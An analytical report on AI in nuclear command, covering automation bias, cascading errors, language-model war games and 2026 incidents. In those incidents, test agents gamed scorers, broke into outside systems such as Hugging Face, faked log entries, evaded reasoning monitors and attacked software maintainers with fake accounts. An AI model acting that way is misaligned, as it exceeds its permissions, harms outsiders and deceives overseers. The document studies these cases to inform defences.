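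Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, argued in 2019 that the United States may need a counterpart to Perimeter. They reason that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. An enemy might therefore hope to destroy American NC3 before the president could order retaliation. If retaliation did not depend on the president surviving and being able to communicate with the forces, the enemy would have less to gain by striking first. The system they proposed would be "based on artificial intelligence", so it could go well beyond Perimeter's fixed rules.

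Their argument depends on the claim that people could not retaliate after such a strike. But retaliation doesn't have to be quick if some forces can survive, and Hays describes submarines as the most survivable part of the American arsenal. Delegation is an older way to deal with the loss of a president. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to others in various circumstances. Delegation has its own dangers, but a person who holds the authority can still doubt a warning. An automated system meant to deter a war could start one by misreading its sensors.

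American officials have shown little interest in automated launch. McGuire recalls that in 2021, when he suggested that the government promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon staff asked why anyone would want to do that.

### An experiment on automated threats

Perimeter was defensive, but the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz investigated whether automated launch could also help an aggressor. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a computer can no longer easily back down, so the threat might become more believable. The usual comparison is with a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

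The experiment used two samples of the British public and 117 members of Parliament (MPs). In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Everyone first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Each member of the public read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

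The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| Sample | Was nuclear use seen as more likely? | Were people less willing to defy the threat? | Was an accident seen as more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
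| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant difference |

Respondents in the first survey read a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The other two surveys left that sentence out, which made the difference between the versions less stark and the test harder.

The results for MPs are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. The nine-point difference represents only about ten of the 117 MPs, so the finding needs repeating. Most of the effect came from making the threat explicit. On a seven-point scale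 of opposition to defying Russia, the MPs' average was 0.39 points higher for the explicit threat under Putin's control than for the vague warning, and 0.56 points higher for the automated threat than for the vague warning.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later summarised the study in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The study found the effect on credibility among the public but not among the MPs.

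The experiment's conditions also favored automation. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of this, and they might suspect it of keeping a way to switch the system off.

Schwartz and Horowitz present their result as a danger and say that states should not adopt such systems. If automation makes threats even slightly more effective, a state that is losing a conventional war or fears a strike on its leaders might be tempted to use it, though they think most leaders are unlikely to go that far. That state would also risk a malfunction or a hack. A system that used machine learning would be harder to understand than Perimeter, which followed fixed rules. They also found that explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, made the British public more hostile to Russia and more willing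 to spend on defense, so a threat that brings an aggressor a short-term gain might hurt it later.

### How far up the scale the arguments reach

The arguments support different steps on the scale of AI placement, which runs from sharing a building with a command system (step 1) to sitting on the path of an order (step 6). Maintenance and logistics need only step 2, or step 3 if the software reads live data from equipment. The argument about warning data supports step 3. Cotton's wish for faster options points toward step 4, but the evidence for that step is weaker because faster options do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

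Cyber defense justifies step 3, where software raises alarms and people respond. The speed of attacks is a reason to go on to step 5 and let agents respond themselves, but the number of false alarms is a reason to limit them to actions people can easily reverse. The fear of falling behind does not support any particular step, because it doesn't show which uses would help. Automated retaliation goes beyond step 6, where the system carries an order that a person has given.

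Rerouting is the officials' only proposal that could reach step 6. Using it for conferences and damage reports requires step 5. But Neuman spoke of getting a message "from the decision maker to the shooter", which would put AI on the path of a launch order, even though a person had decided to launch.

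## How AI errors could mislead commanders

Officials who want AI in command systems promise that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise rules out a computer launching missiles by itself, but a person could still launch them because of a computer's mistake. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that changes the information around commanders, speeds up their decisions and shapes what they believe, rather than from AI with authority over nuclear weapons.

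A hypothetical case shows how this could happen:

1. A model that reads satellite images mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers leaving their base.
2. An analyst writes in an assessment that a rival is dispersing its missiles.
3. A second model summarises the assessment for a daily briefing, and a third uses it to raise an estimate of the rival's readiness for war.
4. A later report cites the briefing and the estimate as two sources. Neither mentions the image model.
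5. A leader with ten minutes to decide reads the report and takes an ambiguous radar signal for the start of an attack.

People make every decision in this example, and any one of these people could prevent the disaster. The analyst could look at the image, the person writing the later report could ask where the claim came from, and the leader could wait. The danger therefore depends on how often people check software output and whether they still can by the time the claim reaches them.

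### How often people accept wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for automation bias, or trusting a machine too much. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from nine countries who had also attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, after they answered, they received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer.

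The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, members of the public switched to the wrong answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. These figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The paper also gives lower rates, 9% and 3.9%, which are shares of all the trials analysed, including those where the AI was right.

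This is fairly good news for armed forces, though it rests on only 20 mistakes by cadets. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. But their index of AI knowledge and experience did not predict who made mistakes, and the public took the test three years before the cadets did, so the cause is uncertain.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The description made little difference to members of the public. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate. However, a nuclear command would presumably install only software it believed was well tested, so its officers would usually be in the situation where the cadets deferred most.

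People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They also report that both groups in their experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the trials analysed. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials analysed matches the total in which the AI gave any advice, so the count seems to include people who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right.

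The experiment did not test errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. It also let participants see the evidence, whereas a president in a crisis may have only a summary and be unable to check details such as the number of wheels on a truck.

### How an error gains weight as it spreads

In a cascading error, one system's mistake becomes another's input. Shanahan warns that a seemingly minor error in one model could have disproportionate effects when several models use each other's outputs. Automation bias makes this worse, because people who trust the first output are less likely to stop it before it reaches the next system.

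Repetition can make a weak claim look well supported. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival is preparing to attack. A report of missiles leaving their bases is ten times as likely if the rival is preparing as if it is not. One such report should raise the officer's estimate to about 9%, and three independent reports to about 91%. If all three repeat the output of a single image model, the correct estimate is still 9%. An officer who cannot tell that the reports share a source will reason correctly from what they show and still arrive at 91%.

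Human analysts also repeat each other's mistakes, so the problem is older than AI. Software can make it worse by producing more reports, faster, and by rewording a claim so its copies no longer look alike. Shanahan adds that several models working together may behave in ways nobody programmed, which he calls emergent behavior. He gives no case of either problem in an actual nuclear command, and he acknowledges that some of the smaller effects may not differ much from those seen before AI. He worries that failures could compound in a crisis, when nobody has time to trace them.

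### Epistemic capture

In his 2026 remarks, Shanahan distinguished automation bias from what he called "epistemic capture", which he considered more insidious and potentially more dangerous. He also warned about AI shaping what commanders believe to be true, so the phrase seems to mean a deeper dependence than accepting one wrong answer. A commander might rely on AI to choose which questions to ask, which evidence to read and which explanations to consider. The commander could then examine every recommendation carefully and still have no independent basis for rejecting it.

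In the West Point experiment, a cadet with automation bias could see the wing and the tail but followed the AI anyway. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so even a careful cadet could not always verify the advice. The measure of automation bias therefore excluded those rounds. A commander who knows a crisis only through AI summaries is closer to the cadets in the harder rounds, and advice to be more sceptical would not help much.

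RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also holds that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation and risk, not through launch decisions, but it presents this as help with thinking under extreme uncertainty. Both views could be right, because a model could help staff by suggesting an explanation they had missed and still do harm if they stopped looking for explanations of their own. The evidence for epistemic capture is much weaker than the evidence for automation bias, because capture would develop over months or years of work and a 12-minute survey can't detect it.

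### Errors inside and outside the nuclear system

An AI error within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), such as a warning program reporting a missile that does not exist, would be sudden and obvious. Officers would know which system had raised the alarm and could check it against other sensors. They might have only minutes, but they would be looking for a fault.

An error in an ordinary intelligence system would usually take longer to have an effect. If an image model mislabelled trucks, no alarm would sound, and the mistake might sit in reports for weeks. Analysts would have more time to correct it but, without an alarm, less reason to look for it. The closest historical example is VRYAN, a Soviet program that never controlled a weapon but was behind the biased estimates of 1983.

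The two kinds of error are most dangerous together. Officers who believe that a rival is at peace will probably suspect a fault when a single sensor reports an attack. If they have read for a month that the rival is dispersing its missiles, the same false alarm will seem plausible.

Testing NC3 alone would miss this combination, so Shanahan wants governments to map the ways AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and give the results to senior leaders. He concedes that the work would be complex and that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. Officers could still use the map to see which of their sources might share an origin.

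### The same model at every site

Suppose two warning channels each give a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000. If their errors are independent, they will be wrong together once in a million occasions. Now suppose that both channels use the same AI model, and that a tenth of each channel's errors come from that model. By the formula for data centers that share a weakness, they will be wrong together about once in 9,900 occasions, roughly 100 times as often.

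As with data centers, adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely help, but reducing the shared portion to a hundredth would lower the rate for two channels to about once in 91,000. These numbers are illustrative. The real shared portion for any warning system is not publicly known.

A language model may give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, each in several versions, and asked every question five times with the options in shuffled order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

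Two headquarters with the same model could therefore receive opposite advice. The disagreement would at least show both staffs that the advice was unreliable, but a staff that asked only once would see a single confident answer. Developers can make a model's answers more consistent, but that does not make them correct, and a consistent mistake would appear at every site.

Using several models should help with some questions more than others. Jensen and colleagues compared the models in pairs and found that 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, and nearly every answer was no. Buying models from several suppliers therefore does not guarantee different answers, although this agreement does not show that the models were wrong.

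### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The best-known evidence on how language models behave in a nuclear crisis comes from war games at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

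On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Three moves reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

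The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Every model has 14 results, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Press coverage has been unclear about what the 95% figure measures. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. In the paper, tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95% of games as well, and at least one side did so in every game.

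The game's rules account for some of the escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. The game counted the most serious nuclear threats at full value only if one side had already used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one early. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models read that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Two of the three moves to all-out war came in that scenario.

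The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's moves to all-out war happened this way. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals include these forced moves. Payne discloses the accidents behind GPT-5.2's two results, but the objection is fair for the table, which doesn't separate choices from accidents. Accidents may have raised the tactical figures too.

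GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another, so evaluators should test models under different time pressures. The scenarios differed along with the deadlines, so he could not fully separate their effects. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and the paper had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

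### From simulated play to real advice

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is closer to advising a leader than to playing one to win, because it asked models to recommend a course of action for a named country. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of the recommendations on escalation were for a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2% for every model, including GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies.

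Part of the gap between the studies comes from how they count nuclear use. The two sides made about 31 choices in Payne's average game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. That is half of Payne's figure, and his rules, briefings and deadlines probably explain much of the rest.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They recommended nuclear threats or use about 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though this gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias. When added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the rate rose significantly for three of the eight models, by up to eight percentage points. An official could therefore unintentionally change the advice by describing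 the same crisis in more desperate terms.

Neither study shows that models are more reckless than people, because neither gave the same task to human experts. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. They also note that multiple-choice questions leave out much of what real advisers do, such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

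The studies also cannot show what a leader would do with the advice. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). A recommendation to use a nuclear weapon would be hard to miss, and most leaders would surely question it. Shanahan worries about less obvious errors, such as a summary that omits a doubt.

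Payne's forecasting data may therefore be more relevant to commanders than the nuclear strikes. Before each move, the models predicted what the opponent would do, much as an intelligence service might. Each model severely underestimated the opponent's next action in 6% to 11% of its forecasts. In one game, Claude wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's restraint, yet predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic attack and won. A leader who read only the forecast would have missed the warning in Claude's reasoning. The opponents were other language models, though, so the error rates may not hold for forecasts about human leaders.

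### People and older computers also make mistakes

One reply to these concerns is that nuclear warning has never been free of error. American systems raised false alarms in 1979 and 1980, long before modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, as NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines* recounts. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false.

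These cases show that a command with AI should be compared with the same command without it, since no perfect system is available. They also show why independent judgment matters. Petrov doubted the computer because the attack it reported did not make sense to him. If he had spent the previous month reading AI assessments that an American attack was likely, he might have found the alarm easier to believe. These cases are also a biased sample, because everyone who has studied them lives in a world where people caught the false alarms in time.

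A well-tested model might make fewer mistakes than the people and programs it replaces. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, list greater confidence in warnings as one of the opportunities new technology offers. For a single channel, a lower error rate is an improvement.

Greater accuracy can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose an old program makes ten errors in 1,000 reports and officers catch nine of them. If a better program makes four errors but officers catch only two, then two errors get through instead of one. The benefit of a better program therefore depends partly on whether officers keep checking its output.

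The risk that two warning channels give a false alarm together depends partly on where the command installs an AI model. Suppose two independent channels each give a false alarm once in 1,000 occasions, so both do so together about once in a million. Installing a new model in both cuts each channel's rate to one in 10,000, but if a tenth of the remaining errors are shared, both give a false alarm together about once in 100,000 occasions, ten times as often as before. If the command installs the model in only one channel and keeps the other independent, both give a false alarm together only once in ten million occasions.

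## How AI agents could exceed their instructions or be subverted

A model that mislabels a truck does no harm until somebody acts on the label. An AI agent can do harm before anyone has read its output. It is a little like an employee with a security clearance and a set of passwords. Such an employee might break rules to get a job done, fall for an enemy's trick, or obey a superior's unlawful order. AI agents can cause harm by three similar routes:

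- *Overreach*: the agent pursues its assigned task by means nobody authorized.
- *Subversion*: an adversary corrupts the agent's training data, the inputs it reads, or the software and suppliers it depends on.
- *Misuse*: a legitimate user directs the agent to an illegitimate end.

An AI agent differs from an employee in that a command might run thousands of copies of it, and a bad tendency in the model would be present in every copy.

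On the six-step scale of AI placement, overreach mostly requires step 5, where a system acts through tools. A model that just returns text can exceed its task only by influencing a reader. An agent's assigned step describes what it is allowed to do, but the agent may be able to do more. Suppose an agent is testing office software on a classified network. If it obtained an administrator's password, it might be able to change a system that carries orders, which is step 6.

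Subversion can do harm from step 2 onward, when a corrupted model might mishandle secret documents. At step 3 an enemy can feed the model misleading data, and at step 5 an enemy who controls the agent can act inside the network.

Misuse also starts at step 2, where an official could, for example, use a document tool to find out which officers had objected to an order. Misuse becomes more serious at steps 5 and 6, where agents replace people whose cooperation the official would otherwise need.

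### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must retrieve a piece of data to prove it has exploited the flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. Some of their tasks were impossible, though the test's designers had not intended this.

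METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks had looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Through a shared service for installing software, some agents noticed others at work and began leaving messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

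Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had broken into another company to look for answers to the test. METR later read the messages and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the required data, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and wanted to get around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

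In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in. A command that ran many copies of similar models therefore could not count on some copies to hold back when others exceeded their instructions.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although METR states that the report mentions every important removal. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. Because there was so much material, METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, which it describes as often unreliable readers.

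### Other incidents in 2026

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic later counted four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. It searched its other transcripts and found nothing as severe.

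Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI had deliberately given seven models internet access while testing them on simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorized actions in the same tests. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the disabled safeguards.

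In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Help Net Security reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The portal is a government system, but it is designed for outsiders to use, so the case is weak evidence of whether an agent could get into or out of a classified network.

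### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

After its own incident, AISI built a simulation to measure how often models do such things. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. In each, an agent had a hard cybersecurity challenge and a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the websites and people, so the agent could not harm anyone. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block hacking.

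GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project, the most serious stage, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. Help Net Security calls these attempts completed attacks, but the institute's count also includes those that the simulated maintainer blocked. Some runs ended before the agent had finished trying, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

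Clearer instructions helped a great deal. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most bad behavior in early testing, Astra took unauthorized action against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. With one added sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs, or 8%, which is still far too high for a command network.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. Each time it received a standard automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. A command that relies on human approval would have to ensure that an agent cannot mistake an automated reply for a person's consent.

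Souly and colleagues consider "simulation awareness" the main weakness of their results. A model that notices it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, and they think this explains some of Astra's behavior. That explanation is less reassuring after the July incident, in which Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as simulated.

OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend more reliably. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This finding and the institute's could both be right, because OpenAI simulated everyday work while the institute built situations resembling past incidents. A command would want to know both rates, since a wartime network would probably produce more situations like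 those incidents than an office does.

### What a model answers and what it does

Security officers interview people before giving them access, but an AISI experiment suggests that questioning an AI agent is a poor guide to what it will do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the July attack in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

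After about four edits, the model answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in conditions where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected it was being tested. The result also depends on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answer and action when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

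### Subversion and misuse

The best evidence on subversion comes from a July 2025 test in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that a successful attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws.

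An outsider would find it harder to get misleading text onto a classified network than onto an unclassified one, but intelligence agencies regularly bring foreign material onto classified networks, including intercepted messages and captured documents. An agent that reads this material may be reading text that an enemy wrote to mislead it.

An enemy could also tamper with a model's training data long before a government buys the model. AISI reported in October 2025 that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested such attacks may be easier than people had believed. Separating the network does not protect against this, because the government would install the corrupted model itself.

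An AI agent that exceeds its instructions can also subvert other agents. In the July incident, Mythos 5 also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants into doing things their users had not intended.

None of these incidents involved an official directing an agent to do something unlawful, so the concern about misuse rests on how institutions work. A minister who wanted to seize authority belonging to someone else in the line of succession would currently need help from the people who keep the records, issue the credentials and connect the calls. Any of them could refuse, stall or ask for a signed order. If agents did that work, the minister might need only a login with the right permissions.

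An AI agent can refuse an unlawful order, but it might also refuse a lawful one during an attack, so a command can't treat every refusal as a safeguard. A government could reduce the danger of misuse by requiring two people to approve the most sensitive changes, so that no official could direct the agent alone.

### From test networks to a command data center

In these incidents, agents exceeded their instructions and, in one case, defeated the controls around them. Armed forces are now putting agents on their own networks, where an agent might do the same and could affect warnings or orders. The strength of this inference depends on how closely the isolation, models and tasks on military networks resemble those in the incidents.

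| Case | Internet access | Safeguards | Did agents act against real outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | OpenAI tried to prevent it, and the agents got around the controls | Reduced | Yes |
| Claude models in a partner's tests | On by mistake | Cyber safeguards off | Yes |
| AISI's July tests | On by choice | Cyber classifiers off | Yes |
| AISI's GPT-6 Astra test | Simulated | Cyber classifiers off | No |

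*Isolation.* The agents in the first three cases reached the internet, so each must have had a connection to it. A classified network should be a much stronger barrier if it is as separate as its owners believe. The Claude incidents are a warning here, because the instructions described the models as isolated when they were not.

Isolating a classified network also protects outside systems better than it protects the command systems on that network. An agent confined to the network can't attack Hugging Face, but it may share the network with warning displays and message systems. OpenAI's agents found each other through a service they all needed to install software, and a command network with many agents would probably need shared services too.

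A test published in December 2026 gives some idea of what an agent could do inside a closed network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain control of its research section without internet access. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

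The test conditions favored the models. Their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was there to respond, and a setup error gave them more internal access than the testers intended. AISI adds that few organizations today run a network entirely on their own premises. That caveat probably matters less for classified networks, some of which are run entirely on-premises.

In Zero Energy, though, the models attacked because the testers told them to, so the test is evidence of their ability to attack. The July incidents are evidence that agents sometimes attack without being told. No public case shows both on a closed network with people defending it. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

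OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model for internal use only, and METR had no chance to test that model itself. A command network would probably run different models, but overreach was not limited to one model or company. AISI has found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability.

The safeguards might differ too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the attack, but METR did not check this. The claim may also be less relevant to a military agent that defends networks, because filters against hacking could block some of its legitimate work and commanders might want them turned off.

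The comparison is weakest on tasks. The agents in these cases were doing hard cybersecurity exercises, and some were given impossible tasks. A tool that sorts documents is not given tasks like these. The US Army's network-defense agents are a closer match, although in October 2026 they still needed a person's approval to act.

War could also make tasks impossible by accident. For example, an agent might be told to restore a link to a base when nobody knows that the cable has been cut, so every permitted method would fail. In July, many agents given impossible tasks looked for methods outside their permissions.

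The incidents are therefore good evidence about agents at step 5 that do difficult technical work, especially when their safeguards are off, but weak evidence about software at steps 2 to 4.

### Separation, narrow permissions and monitoring

The usual answer to the risk of agents overreaching is to isolate the network, give each agent only the access it needs, and monitor what it does, so that a command does not rely on the agent's good behavior. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and overreach in one task in 10,000, or once every ten days on average. If narrow permissions stop nine in ten of those attempts and monitoring stops nine in ten of the rest, one gets through about every 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

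That calculation assumes that the two defenses fail independently, and the Hugging Face case gives reason to doubt this. The agents there gained administrator access to the shared software service, and some found a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the entries it saw were small tests, though it could not rule out having missed larger ones. An agent that gets past its permissions may therefore also be able to mislead the people monitoring it.

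Monitors that read a model's written reasoning to look for bad intentions can fail if the reasoning contains a false excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's analysis, one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in Anthropic's incident, because the model had reasoned that its actions were acceptable. OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade its monitors too, though mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

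People also have to act on what the monitors find. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May.

These failures are reasons to improve the defenses. OpenAI plans tighter network controls, regular automated security tests and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before deployment cannot be the main form of control, because an earlier Anthropic model showed its most worrying behavior only once staff were using it. The paper recommends introducing agents in stages, monitoring them live and requiring them to earn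 renewed authorization.

Haigh advises organizations to be able to isolate a compromised system while critical services keep running. This is especially hard in a command center. If an agent with access to a warning system misbehaves, operators may have to choose between leaving it connected and losing the warnings. To avoid that choice, they would need a standby system that the agent cannot reach.

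### When a rival takes an agent's act for an attack

An agent's overreach could also start a crisis between states. Suppose an agent working for one country's military breaks into a rival's network to finish a task. The rival can trace the intrusion to military computers but cannot see the agent's instructions, so it would reasonably suspect that a commander had ordered the attack.

An AI agent would need some route to a rival's network to enter it. A well-separated command system should not provide one, so the danger is greater in military cyber units, whose work may require outside connections. An intrusion would be most serious if the agent entered a system that the rival also used for nuclear warning.

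In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents divided up the work and followed assignments from a few coordinators. A defender could easily mistake this for an organized, government-backed campaign, and few would guess that the agents were trying to pass a test.

The owner of AI agents may not know that they have carried out an attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. A government in the same position might sincerely deny an attack by its own agents, and if the rival had good technical evidence, the denial would look like a lie.

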